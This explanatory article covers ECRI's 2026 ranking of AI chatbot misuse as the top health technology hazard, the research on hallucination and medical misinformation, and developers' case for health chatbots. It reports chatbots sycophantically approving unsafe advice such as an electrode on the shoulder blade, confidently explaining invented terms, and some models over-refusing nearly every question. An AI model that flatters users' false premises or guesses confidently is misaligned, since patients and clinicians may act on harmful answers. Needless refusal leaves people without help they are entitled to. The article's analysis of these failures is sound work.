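# ECRI's 2026 warning on the misuse of AI chatbots in healthcare

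## What ECRI published and how it ranks hazards

ECRI is an American nonprofit organisation that tests medical devices, investigates accidents involving them and advises hospitals on safety. Every year it publishes a list of ten health technology hazards. On 21 January 2026 it released the 2026 list, which ranked "the misuse of AI chatbots in healthcare" first. The trade press reported it the same day, including Healthcare Innovation in *Chatbot Misuse Tops ECRI's Health Technology Hazard List* (2026).

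The warning covers conversational programs such as ChatGPT. Patients, doctors and hospital staff ask them about symptoms and treatments, as well as how to use a device or which supplies to buy. ECRI objects that nobody designed or validated these programs for healthcare and that no regulator oversees them as medical devices. It uses "misuse" to mean relying on them in care despite this, without implying bad intent.

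### The organisation and its readers

According to ECRI's own history, a four-year-old boy died in 1963 after a defibrillator failed in the emergency room where Joel Nobel was working as an intern. Nobel had pleaded for the device to be repaired. The boy's death led to the founding in 1968 of the Emergency Care Research Institute, now called ECRI, and of a laboratory for testing devices independently.

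Since 1972 ECRI has also run a Problem Reporting Network, which lets hospital staff report faulty devices confidentially and free of charge. ECRI's engineers and clinicians look into each report and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if they find a danger. In 2020 ECRI acquired the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which specialises in medication errors. The two run a federally certified patient safety organisation, which collects and analyses healthcare providers' reports of accidents and near misses. In August 2026 ECRI said this collection held more than 8 million reports.

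ECRI cannot ban or recall anything, so its influence depends on whether hospitals and manufacturers trust it. It accepts no grants, gifts or consulting projects from makers of devices or drugs, under rules that it has enforced since 1971 and sets out in its *Conflict of Interest* statement. It does take government work. In November 2026 its president and chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI-enabled devices in real-world use. Health Data Management reported this in *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026).

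The hazards list goes back to 2008. Its readers are mostly hospitals, health systems, outpatient surgery centres, senior care facilities and manufacturers. ECRI also included regulatory agencies among them when it presented its *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2025*. In a post before the 2026 edition came out, ECRI advised hospitals to compare the list with their own risk registers, review it in safety committees and ask suppliers what they were doing about the hazards. It also recommended its own alerts, evaluations and consulting services in the post, so the list modestly promotes ECRI's services too.

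Anyone can download the short version, ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026 Executive Brief*, in which each hazard gets a single page. The full report is for members of ECRI's programmes. In plain words, and in ECRI's order, the ten hazards are:

1. Misuse of AI chatbots in healthcare.
2. Lack of preparation for a "digital darkness" event, meaning a sudden loss of electronic systems and patient information.
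3. Substandard and falsified medical products.
4. Recall notices that fail to reach people who manage their diabetes at home.
5. Syringes and tubing that staff connect to the wrong patient line.
6. Too little use of medication safety technology before, during and after surgery.
7. Inadequate instructions from manufacturers for cleaning reusable devices.
8. Cyberattacks by way of old devices that no longer receive sufficient security updates.
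9. Technology whose design or set-up pushes staff into unsafe ways of working.
10. Impure water in the sterilisation of instruments.

The list also includes insulin pumps and sterilisers, but its top hazard for 2026 is not a medical device, as Rob Schluth, who leads the list's development, remarked in an ECRI webinar. Chatbot misuse still fits ECRI's definition of a hazard, which covers any fault, design feature or method of use that might put patients or users at risk under some circumstances. The entry rests mainly on "method of use", because a program that is harmless when it drafts a letter can become a hazard when a nurse asks it how to set up equipment.

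### What ECRI tested, and what it left out

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned statistical patterns from very large amounts of text. When a user types a question, the program predicts a likely next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. It adds that piece to the text so far and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational product built on an LLM and offered for any subject. ECRI named five: ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Copilot (Microsoft), Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI). A health-specific product is a chatbot, or a feature of one, offered specifically for health questions. OpenAI announced one for the public, ChatGPT Health, two weeks before ECRI published its list. OpenEvidence, a product for clinicians, draws on medical sources such as *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* and is available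 only to physicians. Health-specific products also run on LLMs, but they differ from general-purpose chatbots in their intended purpose and often in the sources and safeguards their makers add.

ECRI tested only commonly available, general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. It deliberately excluded chatbots designed as health applications, such as ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence. These details come from *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*, a summary of ECRI's webinar by the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts state agency for patient safety.

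Short accounts of the warning tend to omit the exclusion of health-specific products. Healthcare Dive, for instance, did not mention it when reporting the warning alongside figures OpenAI had released the same month on how many people ask ChatGPT about health. ECRI's list was not a judgment of ChatGPT Health, though readers could easily take it for one because the two announcements came two weeks apart. ECRI publishes a list every year and had told hospitals beforehand that the new edition was coming. It limits the list to what it calls generic hazards, the risks that come with a type of technology, and leaves out problems with particular models or suppliers, so even ordinary ChatGPT is not judged individually. ECRI did not test the health-specific products, so its findings give no reason to call them safer or more dangerous than other chatbots.

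The public knows little about ECRI's tests. In the brief, ECRI reports instances of LLMs recommending products, or ways of using products, that could harm patients or staff. Its press release, *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, adds an example in which a chatbot approved an unsafe position for an electrode. Neither document states how many questions ECRI asked, which model versions it tested, how it judged the answers or what share were wrong. The examples show that bad answers occur, but without these details nobody can work out how often, or repeat the test on the models that have since replaced those ECRI used.

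ECRI says the members' edition contains detailed descriptions of the hazards and step-by-step recommendations for dealing with them. This detail is the main thing missing from the brief, whose page on chatbots ends with general advice to scrutinise the answers and never use them in place of professional judgment. ECRI's public description of the members' edition does not mention test data.

### How a topic gets on the list

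ECRI's engineers, scientists, clinicians and other patient safety analysts start the process by nominating hazards. They draw on incidents they have investigated, devices they have tested in the laboratory and their observations of hospitals at work. They also read the literature and talk to clinicians, technology managers, purchasing staff, administrators and suppliers. In addition, they use the thousands of problem reports that ECRI receives through its reporting network and the data that hospitals share with its patient safety organisation.

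A wider group then reviews the nominations and selects ten. It consists of outside advisers, whom ECRI does not name in the brief, and professionals from ECRI's programmes and affiliates. ECRI uses their feedback to produce the final report, weighing factors that include the following six.

Severity is the likelihood that the hazard could cause serious injury or death. Frequency is how likely the hazard is and whether it occurs often. Breadth is whether many facilities are likely to encounter the hazard, or whether its consequences could spread to many people. Insidiousness is how hard the problem is to recognise, and whether it could lead to a chain of further errors before anyone finds it. Public profile covers likely publicity, past media coverage, bad press for a hospital, and interest from regulators or accrediting bodies. Preventability is whether practical action now could prevent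 the problem or at least reduce the risk, and ECRI also considers whether raising awareness would help.

These factors do not all work in the same way. Every topic on the list must be preventable to some degree. Beyond that, any one of the other five can be enough by itself. As a formula, a topic is eligible if it is

*preventable* and (*severe* or *frequent* or *widespread* or *insidious* or *prominent*).

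This test is deliberately loose. It can admit a rare but deadly fault or a common nuisance that spreads widely. In principle, a topic could qualify because it is preventable and in the news. The test determines only which topics are eligible. ECRI's brief includes no weights, scores or vote counts for choosing among them or ranking them from first to tenth. ECRI describes the result as its judgment about which risks need attention now.

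ECRI has not published a rating of chatbots on each factor, but some of the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. The hazard is broad because anyone with a phone can use a chatbot, and insidious because a wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one. Chatbots also have about as high a public profile as any technology on the list. The hazard may be partly preventable, since a warning might itself change how people use them. Severity and frequency are harder to judge from what ECRI has made public.

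### What first place means

ECRI warns readers of the brief that its topics are not necessarily the most frequently reported problems or the ones with the most severe consequences, although it considers both. For example, it ranks chatbots above misconnected tubing, the fifth hazard, even though it notes that patients have died when feeding solution meant for the gut went into a vein. On the page about chatbots, ECRI mentions no deaths or injuries, only answers that could lead to harm.

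ECRI could hardly have ranked chatbots by a count of harms. Seven months after the list came out, it noted that healthcare has no central way to track how often AI tools produce incorrect or misleading output, or how often that output reaches a patient. ECRI did not add an explicit pathway for suspected AI errors to its reporting network until then. According to Schabacker, the first reports had begun to come in by mid-November 2026.

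ECRI's experts ranked chatbot misuse first because they thought it deserved attention in 2026 ahead of nine other hazards, given how far it might spread and what people could still do about it. Their opinion deserves weight because ECRI has long experience of how technology fails in hospitals, but the ranking does not show that chatbots injure more patients than any other health technology. ECRI locates the risk in how people understand and use chatbots, as the Betsy Lehman Center reported, and does not claim that chatbots are inherently dangerous.

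### AI on earlier lists

ECRI's warnings over some years led up to this entry, though the earlier ones concerned quite different technologies. Its *Artificial Intelligence Healthcare Resource Hub* includes a timeline of its AI warnings, with entries from two yearly lists, one of health technology hazards and one of patient safety concerns.

| Year | AI among the health technology hazards | AI among the patient safety concerns |
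|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8th: AI for diagnostic imaging may misrepresent some groups of patients | no entry |
| 2022 | 7th: AI that reconstructs medical images can distort them | no entry |
| 2023 | no entry | no entry |
| 2024 | 5th: insufficient governance of AI in medical technologies | 4th: unintended consequences of adopting technology, including AI |
| 2025 | 1st: risks with AI-enabled health technologies | 2nd: insufficient governance of AI in healthcare |
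| 2026 | 1st: misuse of AI chatbots | 1st: the "AI diagnostic dilemma" |

The subject in the hazards column changes almost every time. The early entries concerned imaging software, a specialised product that radiology departments buy. In 2024, ECRI (2024) ranked the difficulty of using medical devices at home first, and the AI entry concerned how well institutions oversee the AI in their medical technologies. AI itself came first a year later, and ECRI's *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list* gave applications for diagnosis, documentation and scheduling as examples. Hospitals still choose, pay for and can switch off those applications, whereas the chatbots of 2026 are mostly consumer products that patients and staff can open on their own phones whatever the hospital has decided.

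AI topped the list in both 2025 and 2026, but the two entries describe different hazards, and different people are in a position to act on them. Saying that "AI tops the list for the second year running" is therefore true but a little misleading. The broader 2025 entry also still applies. ECRI cautions that a topic's removal from the list does not mean it no longer deserves attention, and that most such hazards persist.

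The other list also causes confusion, because it too ranks an AI problem first. In March 2026, within two months of announcing the hazard list, ECRI published its ten patient safety concerns for the year with ISMP and put "navigating the AI diagnostic dilemma" at the top. That entry is about the AI tools that healthcare organisations use to interpret symptoms and clinical data, and about clinicians who might trust them too much and miss a diagnosis or get it wrong. The rest of the list extends well beyond technology, to rural hospital closures, federal funding cuts and staff shortages.

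ECRI also compiles its list of patient safety concerns differently from its list of technology hazards. According to Advisory Board's *ECRI names the top 10 patient safety concerns* (2026), members and the public can nominate topics, and the experts then apply five criteria: severity, frequency, breadth, insidiousness and profile. These criteria do not include preventability, the one condition every technology hazard must meet.

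The 2026 hazards list was still the latest in mid-November 2026, when ECRI's timeline had no entries for 2027. The next edition may come soon. ECRI has no fixed date for the list, but the 2025 edition was out by 6 December 2024, when Wicklund (2024) reported in *AI Tagged as the Top Tech Hazard of 2025* that AI had risen from fifth place to first.

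## Why ECRI calls chatbot use a hazard

ECRI's argument starts from the usefulness of chatbots. When it announced its January 2026 webcast, *The Misuse of AI Chatbots in Healthcare*, ECRI acknowledged that their answers are fast and often good. Occasionally, though, an answer is dangerously wrong, and people who have received many good answers are less likely to notice. Chatbots would be less of a hazard if their medical advice were usually bad, because most people would soon stop asking for it.

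Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's president, emphasized habit. According to the Betsy Lehman Center, he said in the webcast that using chatbots has become normal and that people stop questioning something that seems helpful and definitive. Blum's *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care tops 2026 Health Tech Hazard* quotes him as saying that chatbots have not "suddenly turned dangerous". ECRI can therefore rank chatbot misuse first without calling chatbots inherently dangerous.

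The strongest version of the argument is that people usually ask chatbots about things they don't already know, so they can't easily judge the answers. The answers read like an expert's work whether or not they are correct, so people can't use the tone to spot errors either. Most answers turn out well, so people check fewer of them over time, and nobody catches a harmful one when it appears.

If this is right, better chatbots may not lead to fewer injuries. As an illustration, suppose that people ask a million health questions, that 2% of the answers are harmful, and that users catch 80% of those by checking. Users then act on 4,000 harmful answers. If a better model halves the harmful share to 1%, but its users check less carefully and catch only half, they act on 5,000. But if only one answer in a thousand were harmful, users would act on at most 1,000 even if they checked nothing. How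 worrying ECRI's argument is therefore depends on actual error rates and checking habits.

The size of the hazard also depends on how many people use chatbots for health advice. In its press release, ECRI cites OpenAI's figure that more than 40 million people a day turn to ChatGPT for health information. ECRI adds that rising costs and hospital and clinic closures could lead more patients to use chatbots in place of professional advice. Some of those patients might otherwise get no advice at all, but ECRI does not make that comparison in the release.

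According to Blum, ECRI's experts think chatbots are helpful for brainstorming, background information and explaining complex topics. ECRI does not ask people to stop using them, but Christie Bergerson, who analyses device safety for ECRI, advised people to check with a human expert before acting on a chatbot's answer.

### The electrode on the shoulder blade

ECRI describes only one of its test questions in the press release. It asked a chatbot whether it was acceptable to place an electrosurgical return electrode over a patient's shoulder blade, and the chatbot said it was. ECRI calls this advice dangerous because following it would put the patient at risk of burns.

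In monopolar electrosurgery, a surgeon cuts tissue or stops bleeding with a high-frequency electric current. The current enters the body through the small tip of the surgeon's instrument and leaves through the return electrode, a large pad on the skin. The current is dense enough at the tip to burn tissue, but at the pad it is spread over a much wider area and should do no harm.

The pad is safe only if most of its surface is in good contact with the body. A fleshy, muscular site usually allows this because soft tissue lies flat against the pad, and muscle conducts electricity well. The shoulder blade is a hard, ridged bone with little soft tissue over parts of it, so a pad there may press firmly on the raised parts and lift away from the skin elsewhere. Bone also conducts less well than muscle, so the current tends to crowd into better-conducting paths. Both effects push the same current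 through a smaller area.

Some simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Current density is the current divided by the area through which it flows:

*J = I / A*

A current of 0.5 amperes spread over 100 square centimetres has a density of 5 milliamperes per square centimetre. If only 25 square centimetres make good contact, the density rises fourfold, to 20. Local heating is proportional to the square of the density, so it rises sixteenfold. The total heat under the pad rises only fourfold because the heated area is a quarter of the original, but burns depend on the local heating. This calculation assumes that the current spreads evenly over the remaining contact area, whereas in practice some spots would get even hotter.

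The example suits ECRI's argument because the mistake is easy to miss. To an untrained person, the upper back looks like a convenient flat place for a pad, and a wrong "yes" from a chatbot sounds the same as a right one. A patient under general anaesthesia cannot complain of the heat. A nurse could still catch the mistake by checking the manufacturer's instructions for the pad, but ECRI worries that people who have come to trust a chatbot will not check.

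### Other errors, and how often they happen

ECRI's experts say chatbots have also suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended needless tests, promoted poor medical supplies and invented body parts. ECRI warns in *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026* that even "seemingly innocuous" questions, such as how to use a device or what to buy, can seriously affect patient safety.

The warning makes sense because a chatbot's bad advice can affect many patients in a hospital. A patient who gets a wrong diagnosis from a chatbot may still see a doctor, who has a chance to correct it. But a hospital buyer who chooses a poor product on a chatbot's advice can expose every patient on whom the staff use it, and the nurse who opens the packet does not know a chatbot was involved.

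ECRI has not published its prompts or error rates, so these examples don't show how common such errors are. Readers can't tell from the press release whether ECRI received the electrode answer on the first attempt or after a thousand harmless ones. The wording of the prompt also matters, because a model may reject a false idea when asked about it neutrally but accept it when the question assumes it is true.

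ECRI's practice with medical devices may explain why it relied on examples. If one defibrillator fails because of a design fault, other units of the same model probably share the fault, so a single case can justify an alert. This reasoning applies less well to chatbots, because the same model can answer the same question differently on different attempts, and developers often replace their models. ECRI's new reporting pathway for AI errors, covered in Taylor's *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (2026), will not supply an error rate by itself, since hospital staff have no reason to report the answers that were fine.

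Even a good error rate would not show how much each error matters. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 orthodontic questions to five LLMs, and 45 of the questions named something that does not exist. The researchers also sorted the errors by severity, because a plain count gives an invented citation the same weight as an invented treatment protocol, although a clinician would act on them very differently. ECRI's examples would need to be sorted the same way, because a burn is more serious than an unnecessary blood test.

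In its *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026*, ECRI attributes chatbots' incorrect medical advice to hallucinations, biases in the training data and the models' "predisposition toward pleasing the user". Other researchers have published experiments on these weaknesses.

### Why models guess

A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that an LLM presents as fact. ECRI attributes hallucinations to LLMs predicting words without really understanding them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact explanation. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, so people inside the company share much of ECRI's diagnosis.

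The researchers start with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but a stranger's birthday doesn't, so the model can only learn it from text that mentions it. If the text mentions it once or never, the model still learns what a birthday looks like and can produce a plausible but wrong date. The researchers asked one open-source model for Kalai's own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different incorrect dates.

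To prove that such errors are to be expected, Kalai and colleagues compare two tasks. One is to write a valid statement. The other is to look at a statement and classify it as valid or not, which is in a sense easier. They show that, apart from correction terms that are often small,

*error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying*.

When a model cannot tell true statements from false ones, it will therefore also write false ones. Birthdays, for example, are facts without a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays after pretraining, even if every sentence in the training text is true. This result does not depend on the model predicting one word at a time, and the researchers point out that people speak that way too. ECRI is right that LLMs predict words, but by this account that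 is not the main reason they make things up.

After pretraining, developers refine the model and measure it on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Guessing therefore always scores better on average than "I don't know". Even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right averages 0.1 points. Of the ten well-known benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

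They propose to tell the model in advance how sure it must be, and to deduct points for wrong answers accordingly. For a required confidence *t*, the penalty is *t* / (1 − *t*). At 90% a wrong answer costs nine points, so the expected score of a guess is

*p* − 9(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than 0.9. A model that wants a high score, so to speak, would then do what a careful doctor does and keep quiet unless it had good grounds.

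Human raters can add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and how people often favour a confident, fluent answer over a hedged one. A plausible fabrication can then earn more reward than an admission of uncertainty. However, Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of feedback has also reduced some hallucinations, including common misconceptions.

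In *PhantomBench* (2026), Jung and Gonen measured how often this leads to an invented answer. They recombined pieces of real terms and names into 62,411 new ones, nearly half of them medical, such as "urodynamic carotid stenosis". They threw out any that turned up in a collection of more than three billion documents. Since the remaining terms do not exist, any explanation of one counts as a hallucination.

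Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash was tested on a sample of about a thousand invented medical, scientific and legal terms. When asked whether a term existed, it failed to reject it in 6.3% of cases, but when asked what the term meant, it supplied a meaning in 41.6%. Few patients will ask about an invented disease, but the test is still relevant to people with rare diseases because Jung and Gonen found that models treat rare real terms in much the same way. Across eight models, the rate of declining to answer for invented terms had a correlation of 0.78 with the rate for rare terms and 0.31 with the rate for common ones.

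Extra medical training reduced hallucinations in one model and increased them in another. Given invented medical terms, the small model MedGemma hallucinated in 47% of cases, compared with 90% for a general model of the same family. BioMistral, another medical model, hallucinated in 76%, compared with 67% for its general counterpart. These are small research models, not the health-specific products that ECRI left out of its tests, but their results are a reason not to assume that a model labeled as medical hallucinates less.

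### Why models agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. If the people who rate answers prefer those that agree with them, training on their ratings teaches the model to agree. ECRI's staff described this result in the webcast, saying that chatbots keep users engaged and tend not to challenge a flawed assumption in a question.

*When Helpfulness Backfires*, a 2025 study, distinguishes this tendency from a lack of knowledge. It uses 550 common drugs, each with one brand name and one generic name. A request that treats the two names as different medicines is illogical, and a model that can match them has the knowledge to object. The models did not reliably object to illogical requests, including requests to write medical misinformation, even when they had the knowledge to identify the flaw. A high score on a medical exam is therefore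 weak evidence that a model will correct a user who is wrong.

Jung and Gonen's test found a similar pattern. Gemini 3.6 Flash treated an invented term as real 6.3% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 41.6% of the time when the question assumed that it did. Jung and Gonen do not call this sycophancy, and the incentive to guess could also explain it. Either way, a patient who asks what dose to take for a condition they have misdiagnosed in themselves needs a chatbot that questions the diagnosis first.

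The wording of ECRI's electrode question may also have encouraged the chatbot to agree, because ECRI asked whether a particular placement would be acceptable. A neutral question about where to put the pad might have produced a better answer. Without the full prompt and repeated trials, nobody outside ECRI can tell whether the chatbot was agreeing, guessing or repeating a mistake from its training text.

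### What models absorb from their training text

If most descriptions of an illness in an LLM's training text concern one group of patients, the model's most likely answer will fit that group best and may mislead other patients. ECRI warns that such biases can reinforce stereotypes and worsen existing health disparities, and Schabacker said that AI could entrench disparities that many people have spent decades trying to remove. The concern is reasonable, but ECRI's press release gives no example of a chatbot treating one group worse than another.

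A large experiment at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, examined a different learned bias, in favour of text that looks medical. The models had to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the team used health myths from Reddit, 300 written descriptions of invented patients, and real hospital discharge notes with one fabricated recommendation added to each. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* gives the scale as 20 models and more than 3.4 million queries, while Mount Sinai's announcement mentions nine leading models and more than a million prompts.

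Overall, the models accepted the false information in roughly 32% of cases, as Reuters reported in *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). They accepted 46.1% of the false recommendations in discharge notes but only 8.9% of the myths from Reddit, according to Dennstädt. Several models accepted an altered note that advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The researchers concluded that the way a claim is written affects whether these models accept it more than its correctness does.

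The comparison between hospital notes and Reddit does not fully establish that, because the claims were different. One of the Reddit myths involved garlic in the rectum, which is easier to recognise as nonsense than a line about cold milk in an otherwise genuine hospital document. Another part of the experiment provides better evidence, because the researchers kept the claims the same and changed only the framing. Models accepted more false claims when the prompt said that a senior clinician endorsed them. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a trade summary of the study, reports that acceptance fell to about one in eight when the prompt appealed to popularity instead. This suggests that the models were responding to medical authority rather than to pressure of any kind, and deferring to medical authority is often sensible but does not help when the authority is mistaken.

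Results also varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while the worst model accepted 63.6%. Size explains part of this difference. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. Several models that specialise in medicine did markedly worse than GPT-4o. Since GPT-4o dates from 2024, the study is a poor guide to how often the leading chatbots of late 2026 make this mistake. Its finding about medical authority may well hold for newer models even if the percentages do not, but someone would have to repeat the test to know.

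### Do chatbots always answer?

In its press release, ECRI also says that chatbots are "programmed to sound confident and to always provide an answer". Schabacker said in the webcast that their design keeps them from replying "I'm not sure".

This is not literally true. Gemini 3.6 Flash declined to explain more than half of the invented terms in PhantomBench, and it declined about 86% of the time when asked when a term originated. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave a date for fewer than 1% of them. MediPhi, a medical model in the Mount Sinai study, refused to answer nearly everything, which gave it a perfect score for resisting misinformation but made it almost useless.

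Chatbots can also refuse harmful requests. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (2026) covers six products, including all five that ECRI named. ChatGPT and Claude resisted every type of prompt for health disinformation, whereas Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI had substantial vulnerabilities. A chatbot that refuses to write disinformation may still fail to admit doubt about a diagnosis. But the products differed enough that ECRI's general description of "chatbots" cannot be equally true of them all.

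The word "programmed" is also misleading, because a chatbot can fail to admit ignorance without developers writing a rule against it. Kalai and colleagues describe an incentive to guess, which developers can change by scoring answers differently. A milder version of ECRI's claim is accurate, since models still answer too often when they lack the knowledge, especially when the question assumes something false.

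Even when a model declines to describe something invented, the rest of its reply can contain false information. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 such replies and found that this happened in 17% of them. The models that were best at declining to describe invented terms also tended to decline more real ones, so a patient who asks about a real illness may be unhelpfully told that it might not exist.

Ordinary users may fare better than these numbers suggest, because the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can search the web before they answer. Jung and Gonen noticed that searching often helps the chatbots recognise an invented term, probably because the search finds no matches. They expect it to help less with rare terms, for which a search finds a few matches, and with languages other than English. Hospitals may also have to turn search off to protect patients' privacy. Kalai and colleagues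 add that a model that has learned to guess may still do so when a search gives no clear answer.

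## Why developers offer chatbots for health

ECRI and the companies that make chatbots agree that a very large number of people already ask chatbots about health. ECRI warns about their misuse, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google responded in 2026 with products that can read a person's medical records. The companies reason that people will ask anyway, often when no doctor is available, and that a chatbot built for health questions will serve them better than one that wasn't.

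### How many people ask

OpenAI has published both daily and weekly figures for how many people ask ChatGPT healthcare questions. In January, *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) put the number at more than 40 million a day, and *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) put it at over 230 million a week. The weekly figure had risen to more than 300 million by July, according to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

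All three figures are worldwide and cover ChatGPT as a whole, not ChatGPT Health specifically, which OpenAI announced on 7 January. The daily figure could not include ChatGPT Health users because it appeared in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) two days before the announcement. News reports also often misstate the figures. The headline of Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* described the worldwide users as Americans, and eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026) reported 300 million questions a week instead of the 300 million people OpenAI had reported.

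Forty million people a day adds up to 280 million person-days a week, or about 1.2 days for each of the 230 million people who ask in a week. Both January figures are rounded, but most of these people must ask about health on only one day in a given week. If a run of good answers makes people careless, as ECRI worries, the trust probably comes less from health answers than from everything else they use ChatGPT for.

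OpenAI's figure of 40 million people a day asking ChatGPT about healthcare also includes people with questions about bills and insurance, not only those seeking medical advice. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports that, in OpenAI's survey of US adults who had used AI to help manage their health in the previous three months, 55% had used it to check or explore symptoms and 44% to understand treatment options.

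Nearly all these numbers come from OpenAI, but an outside survey does confirm that ChatGPT is the usual choice. Among US consumers who use AI for health information, 84% use ChatGPT and 49% use Gemini, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*.

### Closed clinics and distant hospitals

Developers mainly cite poor access to care. Ashley Alexander, who runs health products at OpenAI, told reporters in July that not everyone can get good care in time, that the average American appointment lasts less than 15 minutes, and that patients then have to work out the next steps alone (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*). Microsoft similarly cites long waits and a shortage of clinicians as reasons for its own product.

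OpenAI's best-known evidence is that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. local time. A clinic that keeps those hours from Monday to Friday is closed for 123 of the 168 hours in a week, or 73%, so about seven in ten conversations would fall outside clinic hours if people asked questions evenly around the clock. People sleep for much of the time while clinics are closed, so the figure suggests some extra demand in the evenings and at weekends, but it doesn't show that the people asking had tried to reach a doctor.

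The evidence on rural areas has a similar weakness. OpenAI defines a "hospital desert" as a place more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital, and counted an average of more than 580,000 healthcare messages a week from such places in late 2025. ChatGPT users worldwide send billions of healthcare messages a week. Even in Wyoming, the state with the largest share, only 4.15% of healthcare messages came from hospital deserts. OpenAI's state counts of hospital-desert messages for "a sample month" also add up to only about 555,000, less than its average for a single week, so one of the two time periods is probably mislabeled.

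None of this refutes the access argument. American rural hospitals are in trouble. On average, ten a year have closed or given up inpatient beds since 2010, and OpenAI cites an analysis in which 46% were losing money. The company also concedes that AI won't reopen a hospital or restore a maternity unit. But its data don't show what users would have done without ChatGPT. Someone who asks it about chest pain at midnight might otherwise have searched the web, waited until morning, called a nurse or gone to an emergency department. A chatbot may well be an improvement on a web search but may not be on a nurse, and message counts don't show which one it replaced.

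OpenAI offers individual stories as well. Ayrin Santoso, in San Francisco, told ChatGPT about her mother's sudden loss of vision, which her family in Indonesia had attributed to tiredness. ChatGPT warned of a possible hypertensive crisis (dangerously high blood pressure) and stroke. Her mother measured her blood pressure, went to hospital, and has since recovered 95% of the vision in the affected eye. The story is a good example of what a chatbot can do for a family without a doctor at hand, but OpenAI chose it, just as ECRI chose the example of the electrode on the shoulder blade. Neither example comes with a count of cases that had the opposite outcome.

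### Scattered records

The second argument is that patients' health information is scattered. An American patient may have blood tests on one hospital's website, prescriptions on another and sleep data on a watch. Neil Lindsay, who heads Amazon's health business, said that each provider sees "only parts of your health puzzle", as quoted in HME News' *Amazon Medical launches agentic Health AI assistant*. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, named continuity of care and access as aims of ChatGPT Health, according to Small (2026) in *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a ‘Dedicated Space’ for Medical Questions*.

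A chatbot could give better answers if it had access to a patient's medical records. Suppose a patient asks about a slightly high potassium result. The answer should depend on whether the patient has kidney disease, takes a blood pressure drug that raises potassium, or had the same result last year. Many patients wouldn't think to mention any of this, but the chatbot could look it up in the record.

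Patients were already uploading test results to ordinary ChatGPT and asking what they meant, and the new features formalise this habit, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). Developers think a purpose-built product can be safer than this improvised use because it can supply the missing context and its makers can add protections for sensitive data.

However, the records a chatbot reads will sometimes be wrong. OpenAI warns that a medication may stay on the list after a patient has stopped taking it, and tells users to check important details against the original. In the Mount Sinai experiment with fabricated discharge notes, the models accepted false advice far more often from a hospital note than from Reddit, so chatbots may be especially likely to accept errors in medical records.

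### ChatGPT Health and its successor

In January OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space inside ChatGPT with its own chats, files and memories (details ChatGPT keeps from one conversation to use in later ones). Users in the United States could connect their medical records through a company called b.well. They could also link apps such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal. OpenAI first gave access to a small group from a waitlist, and it excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

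The suggested uses were modest, such as explaining a test result, preparing for an appointment or comparing insurance plans. OpenAI wrote that the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", a phrase that matters legally as well as medically. But asking what an abnormal result means is close to asking for a diagnosis, and more than half of the AI users in OpenAI's survey had asked about symptoms.

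The separate space was meant to protect privacy. Information could enter it from ordinary chats, but OpenAI promised that health information would never flow back out. If somebody asked a health question in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT would suggest moving the conversation to the separate space.

Among people with access to the space, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it. People tend to bring up health while discussing something else, for instance when they ask for a recipe and have a food allergy. A member of the product team told reporters that users struggle to separate health from the rest of their lives, according to Fierce Healthcare.

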